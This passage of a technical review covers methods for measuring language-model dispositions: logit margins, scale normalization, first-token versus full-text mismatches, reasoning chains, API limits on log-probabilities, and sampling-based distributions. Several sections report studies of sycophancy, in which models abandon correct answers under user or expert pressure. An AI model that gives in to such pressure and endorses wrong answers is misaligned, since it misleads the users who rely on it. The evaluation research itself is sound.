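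The order of the options changes a model's choice mostly when the model has little preference between them. In Buchanan and Foster's study, order determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It determined the choice in 14% of the comparisons that required a trade-off, and in 42% of those between portfolios that the model valued about equally. An evaluator who only counts answers can therefore overlook position bias when a model is saturated, even though the bias still distorts the margin.

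The last step is to compare the averaged margin with and without the influence under study. Almost any extra sentence will shift the margin a little, so the evaluator also needs a control sentence that should have no effect. Yao and colleagues use "One of the listed options is B", which mentions an answer without recommending it.

### How post-training reduced switching

De Marez and colleagues used this kind of margin to find out why some models give in to pressure less often than others. They tested 56 open-weight models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt offered the correct answer to a factual question and one plausible wrong answer, and they averaged the margin over both orders of the answers. They kept only cases in which the model favoured the correct answer without pressure and had produced it at least once in 20 free-form attempts, so that the test measured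 whether pressure moved the model away from an answer it knew.

They then tried 13 additions to the prompt. In eight, the user asserted the wrong answer at one of four levels of certainty, cited a majority, a random person or an expert in support of it, or offered money for it. The other five were controls with social content but no endorsement of the wrong answer, such as a user who claimed to be a professor. The model switched to the wrong answer in 17% of cases when the user was very unsure, 47% when the user was very sure and 55% when an expert argued for it. It switched in less than 1% of cases under each control.

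A model switches only when pressure pushes it by more than its starting margin. A chat model can therefore switch less often than its base model because it starts with a wider margin, because the same words push it less, or both.

To separate these explanations, De Marez and colleagues compared 23 base models with their chat versions. They used only items on which both versions initially favoured the correct answer, which gave 28,704 paired observations. The switching rate was 23.3% for the base models and 16.3% for the chat models. On its own, that drop suggests post-training taught the models to resist pressure.

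The margins suggest instead that the chat models favored the correct answer more strongly to begin with, but weren't detectably harder to push. The median gain in their starting margin was 10.75 nats. Pressure typically moved the chat models further in raw nats, with a median difference of 2.67, but the researchers found no detectable difference between the two groups after adjusting for the chat models' wider range of margins.

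This is the clearest direct evidence that counting answers can conflate two tendencies. The researchers asked both versions of each model the same questions under the same pressure, and measured the starting margin and the push separately.

Counting switched answers can miss a large difference in margin. When models were offered money for the wrong answer, the chat models switched only 0.7 percentage points less often than the base models, yet their margin was typically 7.19 nats higher. The switching rates were close because they depend on the cases near a margin of zero. Among those cases, the chat models kept the correct answer in 327 where the base models had switched, but switched in 301 where the base models had kept it.

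### The problem of scale

The standard deviation of the starting margins was 3.9 times as large in the chat models as in the base models. This makes raw shifts misleading, because a model with larger logits tends to show larger shifts even if pressure is no more effective on it.

Suppose that post-training did nothing except multiply every logit by 3.9, which is the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.26:

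| | Base model | Same model, logits × 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin (nats) | 2 | 7.8 |
| Push from pressure (nats) | 1 | 3.9 |
| Margin under pressure (nats) | 1 | 3.9 |
| Spread of starting margins (nats) | 4 | 15.6 |
| Push divided by spread | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of sampling the original answer under pressure | 73% | 98% |

The two models have the same top answer on every question, with or without pressure, because multiplying a margin by a positive number can't change its sign. In raw nats, however, the second model looks firmer by 5.8 and easier to push by 2.9. An evaluator who samples text at temperature 1 would also see it give in far less often, even though its training added no new preference or resistance.

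De Marez and colleagues therefore divided each model's shifts by the standard deviation of its own starting margins. The conclusion about pressure changes:

| Change from base to chat model | Raw (nats) | In units of each model's own spread |
|---|---|---|
| Starting margin | +10.75 | +1.10 |
| Resistance to pressure | −2.67 | +0.15 |

The raw figures suggest that post-training made the models easier to push. After normalization, the difference is slightly in the other direction, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to +0.49 when the researchers allowed for variation between model pairs. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a moderate improvement, so the study doesn't show that resistance stayed the same.

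The gain of 1.10 units is a better guide to how much protection the models gained than the raw gain of 10.75 nats, because the pushes grew along with the margins. De Marez and colleagues argue that the raw gain is still the relevant figure because a switch happens on the raw scale, but that applies to a push with a fixed size in nats. The models switched less often because their starting margins grew by more than a uniform increase in scale would explain.

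Dividing by the spread also has a weakness because the spread depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a model favors refusal by 10 to 12 nats on every request in a test. The standard deviation is about 0.6 nats, so a 2-nat shift is more than three standard deviations. If the evaluator adds an equal number of harmless requests, on which the model favors accepting by about 11 nats, the standard deviation rises to about 11 nats and the same shift is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Normalized shifts are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same questions. Even then, a model's margins may spread out because it has learned some facts much better than others, and dividing by the spread would wrongly treat that learning as a change of scale.

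An evaluator can also divide by the effect of a standard intervention. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* copies internal activity from a run with the correct prompt into a run with a scrambled one, and treats the resulting change in margin as one unit. This method doesn't need a spread of questions, but it does need an intervention that is equivalent across models.

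Evidence from inside one model suggests that post-training can strengthen the response to a user's claim. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that asserted a wrong answer. Most of the influential heads were the same in both versions. But the chat model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 on a normalized logit difference, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Stronger components don't necessarily make the whole model respond more strongly, but the result does suggest that an average over 23 pairs could hide real changes in some of them.

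### How far the sycophancy result reaches

The paired analysis covers only 87 distinct questions, all with two options and a fixed format. The 7.0-point drop in the switching rate holds up when the researchers resample the questions (95% interval 5.2 to 8.9), but not when they resample the model pairs, because the effect depends on model size. When each model faced the pressure that worked best on it, the chat version switched less often in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Among models with up to 2 billion parameters, pressure moved the chat versions further even after normalization, by a median of 0.91 units.

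The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether the pattern continues in the much larger models that companies now sell. Its main comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it also can't show which stage widened the margins.

De Marez and colleagues point out that if wide margins protect a chat model from pressure, training that narrows them to reduce overconfidence could make the model more sycophantic without affecting its accuracy. A uniform change of temperature wouldn't make its top answers more sycophantic, because it would shrink the margins and the push from that pressure by the same factor. Retraining might, because it can narrow the margins without changing the push.

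### Moral judgments near the floor

The same margin can show whether something has shifted a model's opinion or moral judgment, even though these have no wrong answer to switch to. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) asked three chat models about everyday moral scenarios in two ways. One version cited a social rule and asked whether the action was acceptable, and the other asked the model to consider the outcomes. Shi compared the total probability of "Acceptable" and "Yes" with that of "Unacceptable" and "No", counting the capitalized and lowercase tokens for each word.

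Shi chose the logit difference because the outputs were close to binary. In 59% of the examples, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 10%, which Shi says makes shifts in probability negligible. That claim is too strong for examples just below 10%, where a 2-nat shift in the logit difference would still be easy to see in the probability.

The experiment used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity as it reads the prompt. Shi's vector pointed along the difference between rule-framed and consequence-framed questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it moved the average margin by 0.6 to 2.9 nats, depending on the type of question. Accuracy over the 240 test questions rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%, or about nine more correct answers. The substantial effect on the margins would therefore have looked small from the answer counts alone.

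The margins also responded to random vectors. At a lower strength, Shi's vector shifted them by an average of 1.72 nats, and two random vectors of the same size shifted them by 0.78 and 0.64. A measure that can register a change too small to affect any answer will also register noise. Had Shi reported only the 1.72 nats, readers could not have known that an arbitrary vector could produce more than a third of that shift.

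Using words instead of letters avoids a preference for option A, but a model may still tend to answer "no". Also asking whether the action is *unacceptable* and averaging the two margins would help correct for that. The models may well have this tendency, since Qwen got only 18.3% of the outcome-framed questions right when the correct answer was "acceptable". Shi suggests that RLHF caused a bias against approving of these actions, but without a base model for comparison, the result can't show whether preference training introduced the bias.

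### Economic choices and the scale of preference

Buchanan and Foster avoid part of the scale problem by measuring a ratio. In their test, a model chooses between two portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, in percent. They assume that the model values a portfolio at

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger dislike of risk. The margin between two portfolios is then $\kappa(V_A - V_B)$, and $\kappa$ is the number of nats the model assigns to each unit of value. Regressing the margins on the differences in return and risk gives two slopes, $\kappa$ and $-\kappa\beta$. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign leaves $\beta$, so the scale cancels.

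The calculation below applies their estimates for four models to one choice between two portfolios. Portfolio A returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, and portfolio B returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%.

| Model | κ | β | Value of A over B | Margin for A (nats) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.0045 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 99.95% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.0031 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 86% |
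| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.0114 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 3.2 | 0.12 | 53% |

Gemma's margin is about 60 times Llama's, but its difference in value is only 1.6 times Llama's. Nearly all the rest comes from $\kappa$, which differs by a factor of 38 between the two models. The raw margins would put Llama closest to indifference, but Ministral has the smallest difference in value in favor of A.

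All 12 models were averse to risk, and the estimates of $\beta$ varied nearly fourfold between them. This variation may not reflect a difference in character, because some estimates changed substantially when the researchers reworded the prompt. Ministral's $\beta$ fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 with either of two other wordings, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with one of them. Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Removing the scale puts the estimates in comparable units, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has a stable preference to measure.

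The scale problem also affects the paper's consistency scores, which depend on the size of a shift in nats. One test added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others and checked whether the odds between the original two stayed the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 out of 1 for consistency and Gemma 4 scored 0.12, which correspond to shifts of about 0.16 and 2.7 nats. Dividing by $\kappa$ gives 4.2 units of value for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma, which reverses the ranking. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over many choices, but they are enough to show that a model with small logits can look consistent simply because all its margins are small.

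Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on preferences they had chosen. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with $\beta$ at 0.0045, and the method recovered 0.00456 on new portfolios. With a target of 0.0001, it recovered 0.000087. These results show that the method can recover a known preference from margins, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour in general, because the training adjusted the same margins that the method measures.

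The estimates describe a choice made in one token, without reasoning. When four of the models reasoned first, their choices became more decisive ($\kappa$ rose in all four), but their attitude to risk did not change in a consistent direction ($\beta$ rose in two and fell in two).

### Whether a belief survives other beliefs

A margin measured at one prompt gives limited information about how an answer will hold up in other contexts. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this more directly. They pair a statement that a model treats as true with each other statement that the model doesn't reject. The belief's stability is the share of those pairings in which its estimated probability stays above a threshold.

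The probabilities come from probes, small classifiers trained to recognise from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true, false or neither. The method therefore doesn't depend on the probability of any answer token. Across 12 chat models and three subjects, the strength of a belief typically explained between 39% and 47% of the variation in its stability, so two equally strong beliefs can differ considerably in stability.

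To see whether stability predicts behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of nearly equal strength and had a user question the model's answer three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, and the 95% interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. Saturation may be part of the reason, because for this test they tracked the probability of the model's first answer, and a fall in the margin from 12 nats to 7 would barely have changed it. Repeating the analysis with margins would show whether the weak result comes from the beliefs or from the probability scale.

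Dies and colleagues also compared the chat models with their base versions on statements that both versions believed. Beliefs were more stable in the chat model in 28 of 36 comparisons. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that chat models were no harder to push, because they didn't match the two versions on belief strength. Stronger beliefs tend to be more stable, so stronger initial beliefs in the chat models could explain the increase here too. Each version also had its own threshold for what counted as a belief, and a lower threshold would make beliefs look more stable.

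A model should give up a false belief when it meets good evidence, so stability isn't always desirable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that inserting a worked derivation into a model's earlier answer could protect a wrong answer from a user's challenge as well as a right one.

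## Checking token probabilities against what the model writes

A margin read from the first token of a reply is useful only if it predicts what the model writes next. With chat models it sometimes doesn't, because the reply may open with a pleasantry or a refusal instead of an answer letter. Before relying on token probabilities, evaluators need to compare them with full replies.

### First tokens and full replies in older chat models

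In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two methods disagree in six chat models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral families. They used 414 questions about public issues from US polls compiled by Santurkar and colleagues, and asked each one with its options in ten different orders. For the first-token method, they took the answer letter with the highest probability. For the other, they let the model write a full reply and used a trained classifier to identify which option, if any, the reply gave.

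The two methods disagreed on 66.2% of the opinion questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, with 7 billion parameters, and on 13.3% for the largest, with 70 billion. They generally disagreed less often for the Mistral models. Refusals were a major cause. The smallest Llama 2 model refused up to 51.4% of the questions, and the largest less than 10%. But a considerable share of the mismatches involved no refusal.

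*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared the two methods on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam OpenAI used to test GPT-4's calibration. The team prompted the models to reply with a single letter.

| Model | Questions on which the methods disagree | Accuracy from first token | Accuracy from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
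| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Random guessing would score 25% on this exam. Gemma scored 5 points above that when graded on its first tokens and 26 points above it when graded on its written answers, so an evaluator using only the first token would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing.

Comparing accuracy also understates how often the two methods differ. Their scores for Llama 2 7B are 8 points apart, but they gave different answers to half the questions. The same could happen with a disposition such as refusal. Both methods might give a refusal rate of 30% but differ on which requests the model refuses.

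*Look at the Text* also found that Llama 2 7B's written answers varied less than its first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. Average entropy across the shuffles was 0.68 bits for the written answers and 1.04 bits for the first-token answers. For Mistral, both figures were 0.52. The earlier study reported a similar difference on opinion questions, but refusals probably account for some of it. A model that refuses a question in all ten orders has an entropy of zero, so it looks perfectly consistent even though it has expressed no opinion.

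These results come from models with at most 70 billion parameters that developers have since replaced several times, so the mismatch rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Larger models and models that followed instructions better had fewer mismatches, which suggests that the problem has shrunk for plain multiple-choice questions. It hasn't disappeared, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put 24% of its probability outside the valid answers in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test.

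Both studies also compared the most likely letter with a single reply, generated by taking the top token at every step. This tests whether the two methods pick the same answer, but not whether a margin of 5 nats corresponds to a rival answer in 0.7% of replies, which someone measuring a saturated disposition needs to know.

### Why the two disagree

The simplest cause of a mismatch is a preamble before the answer. In the follow-up study, the Llama 2 models always began with a space token, and Gemma usually repeated the word "Answer:" before giving its letter. At the first position, the letters A to D could therefore receive only the probability left over from the usual opening. When Wang and colleagues read Llama 2's second token and Gemma's third instead, the results were slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

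The rate at which a model gives answer A in its text is an average over all the ways a reply can open:

$$p(A) = \sum_o p(o)\, p(A \mid o)$$

where $o$ is an opening and $p(A \mid o)$ is the chance that a reply with that opening ends up giving answer A. The first-token margin uses only the openings that are answer letters. In an invented example, a model starts with a letter 5% of the time and picks A in 80% of those cases. The other 95% of its replies open with a sentence of explanation, and only 10% of those arrive at A. The first-token margin favours A by 1.39 nats. In the full text, however, A appears only 13.5% of the time ($0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1$), which is a margin of 1.86 nats in favour of B.

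Refusals are an extreme case of this mismatch. If "I", as in "I can't answer that", has 99% of the probability, the answer letters share at most the remaining 1%, but the first-token method still records the most probable letter as the model's answer. Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on the subject "moral scenarios", and the method recorded an answer to each of them. Those answers may be useful for measuring knowledge, but they don't show that the model refused, so they can't be used to measure its tendency to refuse.

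Evaluators often try to prevent both problems by forcing the format, either by instructing the model or by writing the start of its reply. In Wang and colleagues' first study, telling six models to start with a single letter reduced mismatches in five of them. But firmer instructions about format also tended to reduce refusals, so in a study of refusals the instruction would change the disposition being measured.

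A worked example in the prompt skewed the first token more than the single-letter instruction did. When the prompt included a dummy question with "Answer: C" to show the format, Llama 2 70B's most likely first token was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the instruction and no example. The written answers were more evenly spread, so most of this preference for C existed only at the first token.

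Writing the opening of the reply goes further than an instruction, because it puts the model in a state it might almost never reach by itself. If a model would refuse a question 99.9% of the time, its probabilities after a forced "Answer:" describe what it would choose in the other 0.1% of cases, and perhaps not even that, since those replies might begin differently. These probabilities can still be useful, for example to study how the model might respond to an attacker who can write the start of its replies, but they don't estimate how the model leans when it is free to refuse.

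### Remedies and what they cost

The cheapest safeguard is to report how much probability the listed answers hold, which takes no extra computation. Suppose the listed answers A and B hold a total of $c$, that A's share of that total is $s$, and that a reply which opens with a letter sticks to it. Then the rate of A in the full text is at least $cs$ and at most $cs + (1-c)$, depending on what happens in the replies that open some other way. In the worst case for A, all of those replies go to B:

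| Probability held by listed answers | First-token margin for A (nats) | Rate of B in the text | Smallest margin for A in the text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.3% to 50% | 0 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% to 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 12 | 0.0006% to 1.0% | 4.6 |
| 99.99% | 12 | 0.0006% to 0.01% | 9.2 |

When the listed answers hold 99% of the probability, which most evaluators would consider excellent, a first-token margin of 12 nats guarantees a margin of only 4.6 nats in the text. The unlisted 1% limits the guarantee, however large the margin between the letters grows. This matters little for a model that is split 60/40, but a saturated model could give the rival answer in one reply in 100 instead of the one in 163,000 that the first-token margin implies.

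An evaluator who can run the model directly can narrow the range by sampling many completions from each of the most common unlisted openings and weighting the results by the opening's probability. This concentrates the sampling on the replies that the margin leaves out. The method takes some programming and a few hundred extra generations per prompt.

Scoring whole answers instead of first tokens distinguishes answers that begin alike, such as "I can help" and "I can't help", but the evaluator has to choose which wordings to score. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, split evenly among fifty phrasings, and otherwise complies in one fixed phrase. Each refusal has a probability of 1.8% and the compliant phrase has 10%. Comparing one refusal with the compliant phrase gives a margin of 1.7 nats towards compliance, although the total probabilities give a margin of 2.2 nats towards refusal.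 Whole-answer scoring therefore suits closed questions with short answers and works poorly for refusals, which models can phrase in many ways. Wang and colleagues tested only first tokens and called for other researchers to compare whole-answer probabilities with generated text.

Classifying sampled replies measures the behaviour itself, at the price of reading a lot of text. For the opinion questions, *My Answer is C* compared several ways of sorting replies into options:

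| Method | Replies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Matching text patterns | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral 7B, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The researchers labelled 2,070 replies by hand for training and testing. Most of the gain came from the first 80, so a usable classifier needn't take much labelling, although current general-purpose models may well do better without any training. How the replies are classified can also change the result. The two studies report the same first-token score for Llama 2 7B on MMLU but text scores of 41.0% and 43.1%, most likely because they classified the replies differently.

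Even a classifier with 99% accuracy is not accurate enough to measure rare behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 replies and the classifier mislabels one reply in 100, mistakes could outnumber real cases ten to one. An evaluator can remove the false alarms by reading every reply the classifier flags as compliant, but would also have to read a sample of the rest to find cases it missed.

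To test a margin's size as well as its direction, the evaluator needs prompts on which the model isn't saturated. If the margin on such a prompt implies that the rival answer will appear in 27% of replies, the rate observed in 100 samples should usually be within about 9 points of that figure. Repeating this over prompts with predicted rates between 10% and 90% shows whether the margins follow the logistic curve or whether, say, a margin of 2 nats consistently produces the rates expected from a margin of 1 nat.

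Large margins are more believable, though not fully validated, when token probabilities closely match what the model writes in the middle of the range. Extrapolating to 12 nats assumes that the model has no other way to reach the rival answer. An unusual opening that led to the rival answer with a probability of 0.1% would be too rare to notice in the middle of the range, but it would account for most of the rival answers at 12 nats.

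### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, which creates a further problem for the margin. By the end of the chain, the model has usually stated a conclusion, and the answer token repeats it with near certainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) tracked next-token entropy through the reasoning of five small open models. On school mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5's average entropy fell as it reasoned, whether the chain ended in a right or a wrong answer. Across the models, the fall was steeper in correct chains. A confident final token is still weak evidence that the model was bound to reach that answer, because a different chain might have led to a different answer, and the study generated only one chain per question.

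The probability that matters is the average over all the chains the model could have written:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_c p(c \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, c)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ is a complete chain and $a$ is an answer. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give a more general version that starts from a partly written chain and averages over the ways it could continue. There are far too many chains to add up, so evaluators draw $N$ of them at random and take the mean:

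$$\hat p(a \mid q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(a \mid q, c_i)$$

Suppose an evaluator draws ten chains. Seven end with answer A at 99.9% and three end with answer B at 99.9%. The estimated probability of A is

$$0.7 \times 0.999 + 0.3 \times 0.001 = 0.6996$$

or about 70%, which is a margin of 0.85 nats. Anyone who looked at a single chain would have seen a margin of 6.9 nats, in favour of A or of B depending on the draw. The overall entropy is 0.611 nats, of which only 0.008 comes from uncertainty at the answer token. The rest, nearly 99%, is disagreement between chains.

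Averaging the ten margins instead of the ten probabilities would give 2.76 nats, or 94%, which is wrong. Averaging margins suits option order, where the position bias cancels out. But the model writes each chain with some probability, so here the evaluator has to average the ten probabilities.

The token probabilities add almost nothing here. Counting the final answers gives 70%, and using the log-probabilities gives 69.96%. The number of chains limits the precision, and seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. If all ten chains had ended in A at 99.9%, the formula would return 99.9%, but the model might still reach B in up to 26% of chains. So with a reasoning model, precision again depends on the number of samples, which the margin was meant to avoid, however confident each chain is.

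Reading the answer token before any reasoning doesn't solve this, because it measures how the model answers without reasoning, not how it answers on average across the chains of reasoning it would normally write. Buchanan and Foster's results changed when their models reasoned first.

A partly written chain of thought can be more informative than a finished one. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stopped chains at several points, sampled many continuations from each point, and recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed. In one of their examples, 12 was the most likely answer at first but 18 later overtook it, a switch that readers couldn't detect from the final answer. An evaluator could use the same method to find, for example, the step at which a model shifts from complying with a request to refusing it, and how close the decision was until then.

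They ran this on sixteen open models and four sets of problems with known answers. One measure was the effective number of answers still in contention, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the answers. For the 70/30 example above, it is 1.84. This number varied about twice as much between chains from the same model on the same set of problems as between models (standard deviations of 1.09 and 0.53). Some of the spread between chains comes from differences between the questions, but it is still a good reason not to compare two models on a handful of chains. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every stopping point needs its own batch of continuations. So far, the evidence comes from problems with right answers, not from refusals or opinions.

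### What outside evaluators can obtain

An evaluator can read every logit of an open-weight model, set any temperature and write the start of the model's reply. Providers of the leading closed models allow much less, and they restrict their newest models the most.

Anthropic no longer lets users adjust sampling on several recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5, requests with a non-default temperature, top_p or top_k return an error, as they did on Opus 4.7. (Top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, and top_k limits it to a fixed number of the most likely tokens.) Users can turn off Opus 5's reasoning if they set its effort level to high or below.

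According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the sampling restrictions still apply to both models, and users can no longer turn reasoning off. In these models and Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning is always available and the model determines when to use it. In Anthropic's tests at medium effort or above, a line in the prompt asking for a direct answer didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also reject requests in which the user has written the start of the reply, which rules out the forced "Answer:" method. The guide's list of baseline settings includes no option for log-probabilities.

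According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities or set temperature and top_p only when reasoning effort is "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so the last two can't return log-probabilities. The 3 September 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms that Astra doesn't support log-probabilities or custom values for temperature and top_p.

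| Model | Can users turn reasoning off? | Custom temperature | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No | No | None listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below | No | None listed |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |

These rules change from one release to the next, so evaluators should test them with a real request. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, users found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities while other models in the GPT-5 series rejected the request. With one combination of settings, GPT-5.1 returned neither log-probabilities nor an error, so a script that only checked for errors would have missed the problem.

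OpenAI returns log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Terra's default reasoning effort is medium, so most of its users probably get answers produced with reasoning, and a margin measured with reasoning off may not predict those answers. An evaluator can check by sampling the same questions with reasoning on and comparing the rates.

An evaluator who cannot set the temperature also loses an efficient way to measure preferences when one answer appears almost every time. At temperature 2, a single-token answer with a margin of 12 nats has an effective margin of 6, and its rival appears about once in 400 replies instead of once in 163,000. At the default setting, the evaluator has to find the rival by changing the prompt or drawing far more samples. Restrictions on temperature may also explain part of Parikh's finding that requesting temperature 0 did not reduce variation in many recent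 models.

Companies that withhold the reasoning itself do less harm to a measurement of rates. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, from Anthropic, states that these models never return their raw chain of thought, only a summary or an empty field. Each new reply still comes from a new chain, so counting final answers averages over chains correctly. However, outsiders can't stop a chain halfway to see which answers are still possible.

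Older models that return log-probabilities are also being retired. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. After that, outside researchers won't be able to repeat earlier measurements of these models' token probabilities.

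## Getting a graded measure from sampled answers

Several of the newest closed models return no log-probabilities, so an evaluator has only the text they write. Repeating a question often fails to produce a graded result from that text, because the model keeps giving the same answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer US opinion-poll questions in the role of people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times at temperature 1. For 57 of the pairs, the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and for 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

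They then asked a different question. Instead of collecting one answer per persona, they asked the model once for the percentage of the public that would choose each option. To compare the two methods with the real poll results, they used total variation distance:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

The distance is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. If the public splits 50/30/20 over three options and a model always picks the first, the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5$, so half of the model's answers would have to change to match the public's. Over 100 poll questions, the pooled answers of 100 personas were on average 0.46 from the public's answers, and the described percentages were 0.22 away. The distance was still 0.48 when Jang and colleagues drew the personas from the people who had answered each question, so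 a poor choice of personas doesn't explain the gap.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the spread

In a simpler test, Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the percentages determined which answer it gave, but it did not give the two answers in those proportions. The margin for A was 14.75 nats, compared with 6.5 when the prompt gave no percentages.

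Temperature divides the margin, and a 70/30 split needs a margin of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ nats. For a 14-nat gap, the temperature would have to be

$$T = \frac{14}{0.847} \approx 17$$

OpenAI's API allows a temperature of at most 2, which would leave a 7-nat margin, so B would appear about once in 1,100 replies. Removing the limit wouldn't help much, because at a temperature of 17 most of the output would be nonsense. A token 50 nats below the most likely one would have about 5% of its weight, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. The right temperature also depends on the question. A 50/30/20 target needed about 7, and one with five unequal options needed more than 55. On 13 of the poll questions, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the distance from the public's answers from 0.479 to 0.463.

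The 14-nat gap comes from an artificial task, and models differ in how badly they fail it. Given the 70/30 instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the more common answer every time, but GPT-5.4 chose it 77% of the time, close to the requested 70%. The paper's title is therefore too broad. Randomising on request is also a skill, so a model may fail at it without having firm opinions.

### How the failure grows during training

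Jang and colleagues ran five such tasks on base models and their chat versions. The average distance from the requested split rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. But on the 70/30 task, Llama's chat version came closer to the requested split than its base model did. For OLMo-2, the distance was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

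The base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models saw none, which could account for some of the difference. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its tuned version, multiplied the difference by a number $\alpha$, and added the result back to the base model. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model, $\alpha = 1$ gives the tuned model, and $\alpha = 1.25$ gives a model whose weights are 25% further from the base model than the tuned model's are.

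| α | OLMo-2, supervised: distance | OLMo-2: top answer's probability | Qwen2.5, chat: distance | Qwen2.5: top answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 40% | 0.198 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 43% | 0.291 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.317 | 48% | 0.459 | 85% |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 55% | 0.519 | 95% |

In the OLMo-2 columns, supervised fine-tuning alone again narrowed the outputs. Extra training by itself doesn't seem to cause the narrowing, since Qwen2.5-Coder, which was further trained to predict text on trillions of tokens, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than its base model. Each OLMo-2 stage builds on the previous one, so the experiment can't show what DPO would have done on its own.

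### Described distributions and lists

A verbalized distribution is one the model writes out as text, such as "A: 25%, B: 75%". *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared this method with reading the probabilities of the answer letters and with asking the model for a string of 30 answers in a single reply. When the researchers told a model how biased a coin was, its token probabilities for heads and tails were badly off, while the 30-flip strings and the written percentages were much closer to the stated bias.

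They then asked models to represent groups such as Democrats or women on questions about politics, global issues, and which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers.

| Model | Written percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
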